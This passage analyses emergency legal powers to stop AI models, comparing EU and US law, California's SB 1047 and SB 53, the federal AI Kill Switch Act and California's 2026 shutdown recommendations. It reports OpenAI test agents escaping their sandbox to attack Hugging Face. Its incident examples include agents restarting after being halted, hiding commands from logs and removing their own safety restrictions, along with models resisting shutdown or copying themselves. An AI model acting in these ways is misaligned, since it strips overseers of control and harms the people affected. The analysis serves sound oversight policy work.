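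Suppose OpenAI had refused to pause in September. The European Commission could have asked it to withdraw its released models from the EU, but a training run in the United States would have continued. The US Commerce Department could have barred foreign nationals from working with the weights. OpenAI would have lost some of its staff, but the Americans could have carried on. SB 53 gives California no power to halt training. Federal agents with a warrant could have seized computers as evidence of a crime, but probably not a data centre that held many other people's work.

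The remaining option was an injunction. California or the FTC might have obtained one within days if either had already known the facts, but OpenAI was the main source of those facts, and a company determined to continue could have delayed telling anyone. The public therefore depended on OpenAI to notice the problem, disclose it and stop, which is uncomfortable when the company has billions of dollars at stake.

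### Four cases

The table applies these powers to four systems that an authority might want to stop:

| System | In the EU | In the United States | How far a stop would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released model that its developer serves | A request to restrict, withdraw or recall it under Article 93 | An export control letter or an injunction | All customers, if the developer obeys |
| A model under internal test | Probably nothing under the AI Act | An injunction, if a plaintiff has a suitable claim | One laboratory |
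| An openly released model | A request to stop offering it | Very little under export law | New downloads, not existing copies |
| An agent run by a deployer | A recall if it breaks the Act; a data protection order if it misuses personal data | An injunction against the deployer | One company, or every user of the same product |

These powers are strongest over a released model, because its developer is known, can shut the model off from one place and wants to stay in business. That is why the June order worked despite its doubtful legal basis. An authority would still have to weigh the harm to customers who depend on the service.

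A model under internal testing may be more dangerous than a released one, because its developer has often removed the safeguards to measure what it can do. Yet authorities have the least power over such models and may not know they exist.

American export rules are also harder to apply to an openly released model because, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, they exempt widely disseminated software. Anthropic's claim to this exemption for Fable 5 would be plausible at most, but a developer whose weights anyone can download would have a much better case. An authority would then have to act against individual users, and could realistically reach only companies it can find.

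The powers available to stop a deployer's agent depend largely on what the agent does. If the human resources department uses one to rank job applicants unlawfully, the data protection authority can already order this to stop, and from December 2027 a market surveillance authority may be able to recall the product. If the finance department's agent is paying false invoices, neither power applies. The bank can block the agent's access if it suspects fraud and its contract allows this, but otherwise the payments continue until someone at the company stops them.

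## Proposed powers to order a shutdown

When the US government wanted two Anthropic models taken offline in June 2026, it had to use an export law. Federal legislators and California officials have since proposed shutdown powers designed for AI. California nearly adopted part of this idea in 2024, when its legislature voted to require developers to build an off switch.

### The off switch that California rejected

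The 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, developers would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and every copy or adapted version under their control. They would also have had to set out in a safety plan when they would use this ability, and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, the attorney general could have asked for the auditor's unredacted report.

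SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it would not have given any agency the power to order a shutdown. If a developer had refused to shut down a model, the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge to intervene.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of how they were used. He also warned that it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. On the same day, he signed a law that expanded the Office of Emergency Services' work on AI (California Governor's Office, 2024).

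Newsom was right that size is a crude measure of danger, since the invoice agent could pay a fraudster whether it runs on a large model or a small one. But requiring an off switch on the largest models would not have made the small ones more dangerous, so his objection is a better argument for extending the duty to smaller models than for dropping it.

SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down a model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted this difference in July 2025, when the bill still included yearly audits from 2030. The final law left out the audits too. Newsom returned to the idea of a shutdown requirement after AI agents escaped from several laboratories in 2026. CBS News reports that he gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes, possibly including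 an emergency shutoff.

### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

By then Congress had a bill of its own. On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company that meets three conditions:

1. It runs an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million, or a product that incorporates one.
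2. It offers that technology to others through an online service or something similar.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The invoice company meets neither of the last two conditions, while the developer of its model probably meets all three. A large software company that sells agents built on another developer's model might also qualify, although it could switch off only its own product.

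If "such technology" in the revenue condition means one particular model, the newest models would escape the law in their first year, because a model released in 2026 earned nothing in 2025. It makes more sense to add up the revenue from all of a company's large models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could clarify this when updating the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days and every year after that. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

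A developer that only publishes its model's weights may not be covered, because it is doubtful that a download counts as something similar to an online service. When updating the definitions, the Secretary must at least consider how companies release their weights.

### What the company would have to build

The Secretary would have to issue a rule on stop controls within 90 days. A covered company would need to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The company would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

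The Secretary must also consider requiring controls short of a shutdown. A company might slow the model down, disable one capability, or move customers who depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The hospital that uses a model to sort X-rays would benefit most from a backup or an earlier version, because its patients would not have to wait while someone found another way to sort the X-rays.

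The list does not mention training, which SB 1047 expressly included. The bill also does not require a company to test its controls before an emergency. It requires CISA to publish standards for shutting down a model, but these would be voluntary and could come out up to three months after the deadline for the binding rule.

The grace period makes the bill's lack of required tests a bigger problem. Under the bill, a "technical defect" that would otherwise cause a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A developer could receive a shutdown order, discover that its off switch does not work, repair it 29 days later and owe no penalty. Thirty days is a reasonable time to correct a faulty report, but far too long to repair a stop control. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring regular tests and removing the grace period for untested stop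 controls.

### What counts as an incident

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

| Covered incident | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down a system, or interference with it | An agent restarts itself after an overseer halts it |
| Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | A model gives a chain of hospitals wrong dosages |
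| A system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | An agent alters its log to hide a command |
| Loss of control, where a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | An agent removes its own safety restrictions to finish a task faster |

The threshold for harm is much lower than SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The other three kinds of incident do not require harm, so the Secretary could act against a model that disabled its monitor even if the model had not hurt anyone.

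But the fourth kind is so broad that it covers trivial cases. Suppose a fraudster's e-mail tricks the invoice agent into paying a stranger €450. The agent has then pursued a goal that the company operating it did not intend. The bill gives examples of loss of control, such as a system obtaining its own weights, but these do not limit the definition. Read literally, the bill would require the model's developer to report the €450 payment to the Department of Homeland Security.

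CISA could receive thousands of such reports and miss the serious ones. A broad definition also gives the Secretary a legal excuse to act against almost any developer, because every widely used model sometimes does something nobody intended. Any order would have to be "proportionate", which should rule out withdrawing a model over €450, but the definition would be safer if it required serious harm or a realistic chance of it.

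### From the order to the court

The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before determining that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary may then order the company to take proportionate action, and the procedure runs as follows:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| As soon as practicable | The company preserves the model's weights and operating data, notifies users as far as it can, and confirms that it has obeyed |
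| After it confirms | The Secretary verifies this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review |
| Within 48 hours of the order | The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
| Within five days of that request | The Secretary decides; if no decision comes, the request fails |
| Within 60 days of the order | The company may take the case to the federal appeals court in Washington |

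The verification step is one of the best parts of the bill. After the attack on Hugging Face, an inspector with a list of related models might have found the second version of OpenAI's research model sooner than OpenAI did.

A company that disobeys an order could owe up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other breaches. Disobeying could still cost less than obeying. If a company earned $55 million a day and half of it came from the model in question, obeying would cost it about $27 million a day and disobeying $20 million. The Secretary can impose the fine only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

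Under the bill, the Secretary can take the stronger step of referring an actual or expected violation to the federal attorney general, who can ask a court for an order backed by fines for contempt.

### The attack on Hugging Face under the bill

In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors present the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face. But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, which may explain why the bill fits the attack so poorly.

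OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have applied, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill's definition requires a controlled environment. The bill does not set that requirement for "other structured testing", so the phrase could cover OpenAI's hacking test even after the agents had left their sandbox. OpenAI could also argue that the sponsors describe the bill as dealing with "deployed" models, while most of the agents ran on a research model that it did not offer to anyone.

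A lawyer for the government could reply that the test covered only the targets OpenAI had assigned, and Hugging Face was not one of them, so the attack happened outside the test even though it started there. The research model also need not be on sale, because the bill applies to companies that offer covered technology to others, as OpenAI does. Once a company qualifies, its duty to maintain stop controls extends to any covered technology "of such covered entity". In any case, GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available and took part.

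The government has the better argument about the research model. The testing exclusion can be read either way, and a judge might hesitate to approve a $20 million daily fine based on wording that unclear. Congress could fix this by excluding only behaviour that stays within the systems and targets the developer has authorised, which would still let laboratories provoke dangerous behaviour in a sandbox.

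No order under the bill could have prevented this attack, however, because the attack had ended before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. An order on 20 July, when OpenAI found out, might have stopped the research model up to five days earlier than OpenAI did.

### A danger without an incident

The bill lets the Secretary issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, describes it as letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill's text, however, such a risk matters only for the less drastic controls that companies might have to build.

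This is a bigger problem for a model that helps criminals than for an agent out of control, because the bill counts loss of control as an incident even when it does no damage. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, secretly tested four popular chatbots in spring 2026. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that all four produced plans for an attack in less than 12 hours, and that experts the office consulted confirmed the plans were viable. Under the bill, the Secretary would probably have to wait until somebody carried out such a plan and killed at least ten people.

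Fable 5 raises the same difficulty. The government had a demonstration that criminals could misuse the model by getting around its filters, which does not fit any of the bill's four kinds of incident well. The sponsors name Fable 5 as a case the bill would address, and complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to stop it. Even with the bill, the export letter might still have been the only quick option.

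### California's recommendations

California's plan would allow officials to act earlier. The state's Government Operations Agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November 2026. The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and a panel of four experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Reich said that the cafeteria at an AI developer receives more oversight than the models the company designs (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026).

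Under the recommendations, the developer would be the first party required to contain a dangerous system. It would have to prepare a containment plan in advance with the cloud companies whose computers it uses. The plan would cover halting training, disabling agents and restricting access, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Independent experts would periodically test whether the plan works. They would also check that a model cannot resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

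These tests fill the largest gap in the federal bill. If a test in March shows that an agent keeps running because its harness switches to another model, the developer can fix this before an emergency in June. Involving cloud companies also matters. Colgan and colleagues at Brown University describe a hypothetical mid-sized firm that runs an adapted model on rented computers. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not cover that firm, because its revenue is too low and it doesn't offer the model to others. An order to the model's developer would be useless, because the developer has no way to stop the agent. The company that rents out the computers could still cut the agent off if it had agreed in advance how to do so.

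California would step in only if the developer could not or would not contain the danger. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Anadolu Agency, reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. Their order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened and update its guidance.

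| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident that has already occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, if the developer cannot or will not act |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other federal officials | State officials |
| Measures | Any proportionate action, including a full shutdown | The least restrictive measure that works, with a full shutdown as the last resort |
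| Review | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | A court, which can suspend the order temporarily |
| End of the order | No set end | When the imminent danger has passed |
| Sanction for disobeying | Up to $20 million a day | None yet; the legislature would have to set one |

California's trigger is better suited to preventing harm, but it is also hard to meet. If the state had known on 27 June that OpenAI's isolated test agents were using a shared message board, it would have had reason to worry, but few judges would have called this compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. Officials would more likely have asked questions than issued an order.

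The report proposes a 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shortened to 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent. If the wider reporting duty had included agents that break out of their isolation, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by 29 June, 12 days before the attack began. Questions from the regulator might then have been enough to stop the test, because a company that has just reported escaped agents would find it hard to let the same test continue.

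### A cap on AI that develops AI

The recommendations also deal with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. CalMatters reports that developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and that the state could limit this use.

In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that such a limit is urgent. He cites evidence that AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of building their successors as early as the summer of 2027. He thinks progress could then become 2 to 20 times as fast, and that limits must be in place within nine months. This forecast is highly uncertain, but a cap takes time to write and enforce, so a state that waited for proof would probably act too late.

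Instead of ordering a shutdown, the state might cap the number of chips that a laboratory's agents can use for AI research. If the laboratory has 100,000 chips, for example, the cap might be 10,000. An inspector could check this from usage records without judging whether any particular model is dangerous.

The inspector would still have to decide what counts as automated research. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to try twenty ways of training a model overnight, then picks the best result in the morning. She set the goal and made the final choice, but the agent did everything in between. The governor's office describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". A company could avoid a rule based on those words by having an employee approve each design without reading it. The cap should therefore count every chip that agents use for AI research,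 whether or not a person approves the results.

Even a well-designed cap has drawbacks. Agents can also help with research that makes AI safer, and a cap would slow that too unless the state exempted it. An exemption would give companies a reason to label as much of their research as possible "safety". A cap in California would also not slow a laboratory that does no business there.

### False alarms and disruption

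An emergency power can do harm if officials misjudge the danger. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued for "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to use new technology unless someone can show that it will cause serious harm. By that standard, officials have too much power if they can halt a model on suspicion alone when millions of people use it.

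The cost of a mistake depends heavily on how long the stop lasts. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *H* is the harm that a stop would prevent and *C* is the cost of the stop to everyone who relies on the model, the stop is worthwhile when *p* × *H* > *C*. Suppose a stop costs $100 million a day and would prevent $5 billion in harm:

| Length of the stop | Cost | Probability needed |
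|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $100 million | 2% |
| 3 days | $300 million | 6% |
| 30 days | $3 billion | 60% |

A law should therefore require much less evidence for a one-day pause than for a month-long shutdown. The federal bill sets no standard of evidence for an order of any length, and California's proposal would require compelling evidence even for a short pause. A reasonable compromise would let officials order a pause of up to three days on credible evidence and require a judge's approval to extend it.

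That would answer much of Thierer's concern, because officials would still have to show that the danger was serious before ordering a long shutdown. Someone who opposes every restriction before harm occurs would still object, but in the example they would be accepting a 50% chance of losing $5 billion to avoid a pause costing $100 million, which is hard to defend.

The calculation leaves out harms that people would not want to put a price on. If a pause stops the hospital's model from sorting X-rays, a patient could die within the first day. The best protection against this is the requirement to choose the least restrictive measure. If only the model's ability to write code is dangerous, the developer can disable that and leave the X-ray service running. The federal bill also requires proportionate action, and it requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when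 writing the rule on controls. The bill should apply the same requirement to orders, since those are what would interrupt the hospital's service.

The bill's duty to notify users is less helpful because it applies only after a shutdown order. Developers could tell hospitals in advance which services might stop and how to prepare.

Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, who also supports the bill, is more optimistic. He compares stop controls to the brakes that let people drive fast, and expects companies that can halt their agents to win more customers. The controls themselves could plausibly attract customers, since a hospital would rather buy a model that its developer can shut down safely. But a customer could reasonably see the government's power to use those controls as one more way to lose the service.

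### Political misuse

A government could also use a stop power against a company it dislikes. This fear is realistic, since a federal court has held that the US government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic in early 2026.

The AI Kill Switch Act offers weak protection against this. The two officials the Secretary must consult belong to the same administration. A company that wants to contest an order without going to court must first take its objection to the Secretary who issued it. The appeals court could suspend the order under its ordinary rules, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The company may lose customers to a competitor while it waits, even if it eventually wins.

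The secrecy of the evidence adds to the problem. The Secretary must explain the decision to Congress, which improves on the private letter that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic. But the bill sets no deadline for this explanation and does not require the Secretary to publish it. It also exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. There are good reasons to keep details of a security flaw secret, but a short public statement of what happened and which kind of incident it was would reveal little.

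California's politicians have political motives too. CalMatters notes that many people expect Newsom to run for president, and his successor might be tempted to make an example of an unpopular company. The recommendations contain three better safeguards: officials need compelling evidence, a court can suspend the order immediately, and the order must end when the imminent danger does. The later investigation would make misuse riskier, but an outside investigator would be more credible than the Office of Emergency Services, which might have helped make the decision.

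Supporters of the bill cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful systems. The result shows strong support for an off switch, but it is weaker evidence that voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to control it. Many voters' views on that would probably depend on which party was in power.

### Who may decide, and what the order would reach

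An official who is unsure of her authority may wait too long. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that the hard part of an emergency power is knowing what evidence triggers it, who may act and whether anyone has tested the shutdown. The federal bill is clearest about who may act, because it names the Secretary, while California's plan is clearest about testing. Both need more work on the trigger, since the federal one covers too much and California's may cover too little.

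If both proposals became law, state and federal authorities could disagree about a shutdown. Suppose California orders a developer in San Francisco to suspend a model that federal agencies are using to defend their networks. The Secretary of Homeland Security might well want the model to keep running. A state generally cannot control how the federal government does its work, so the developer might have to cut off its other customers but keep serving the agencies. If the danger came from the model itself, this could leave the danger in place. The two governments should agree in advance on a procedure for resolving such conflicts.

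Newsom's worry about a false sense of security also applies to both plans. The federal bill uses the same $100 million threshold that he criticised in SB 1047, although the Secretary could change it. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that it is hard to disable models already running on other people's servers. A law can require a developer to control its own service, but neither plan would let an official recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Officials could reduce this risk by publishing a list of the systems they can stop. Legislators should not treat a shutdown power as a reason to skip safety tests before release.

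### Prospects for the proposals

California's recommendations do not bind anyone yet. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reports that Newsom's administration has drafted a bill and that he wants lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. But in a regular session, the state constitution bars the legislature from acting on most bills until the 31st day after introduction, unless three-quarters of the members of a house vote to waive the rule.

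The bill has a good chance of becoming law even if it misses Newsom's deadline. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the report for moving the discussion forward, especially on independent evaluation, though this is not an endorsement of the shutdown power.

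Wiblin sees a court challenge as a bigger threat than Congress. A company could argue that a California shutdown order regulates business far outside the state, because it takes the model away from customers in Texas and Germany. The state could answer that the danger also reaches Californians and that the developer does business in California. Wiblin doubts companies could escape the law by leaving the state, because they cannot move all their researchers within a few months.

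The AI Kill Switch Act had not become law by early December, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The same deadline applies to two other federal bills on AI emergencies, the AI Emergency Button Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act, and to the FRONTIER Act with its emergency orders.

A new version could do better in the next Congress. FedScoop reports that Maggie Hassan, the Democratic senator who requested the secret tests of chatbots, is expected to lead the Senate committee on homeland security. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, has won a seat in the House and promised to introduce an AI safety bill. Either could start from Lieu and Moran's text and add California's tested containment plans, its earlier trigger and its quicker access to a judge.

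The same ideas could fill smaller gaps in Europe. The EU could amend the AI Act to add an emergency procedure and a daily fine to the European Commission's existing power over general-purpose models. Britain would need a new Act of Parliament to create a standing power to stop dangerous models.
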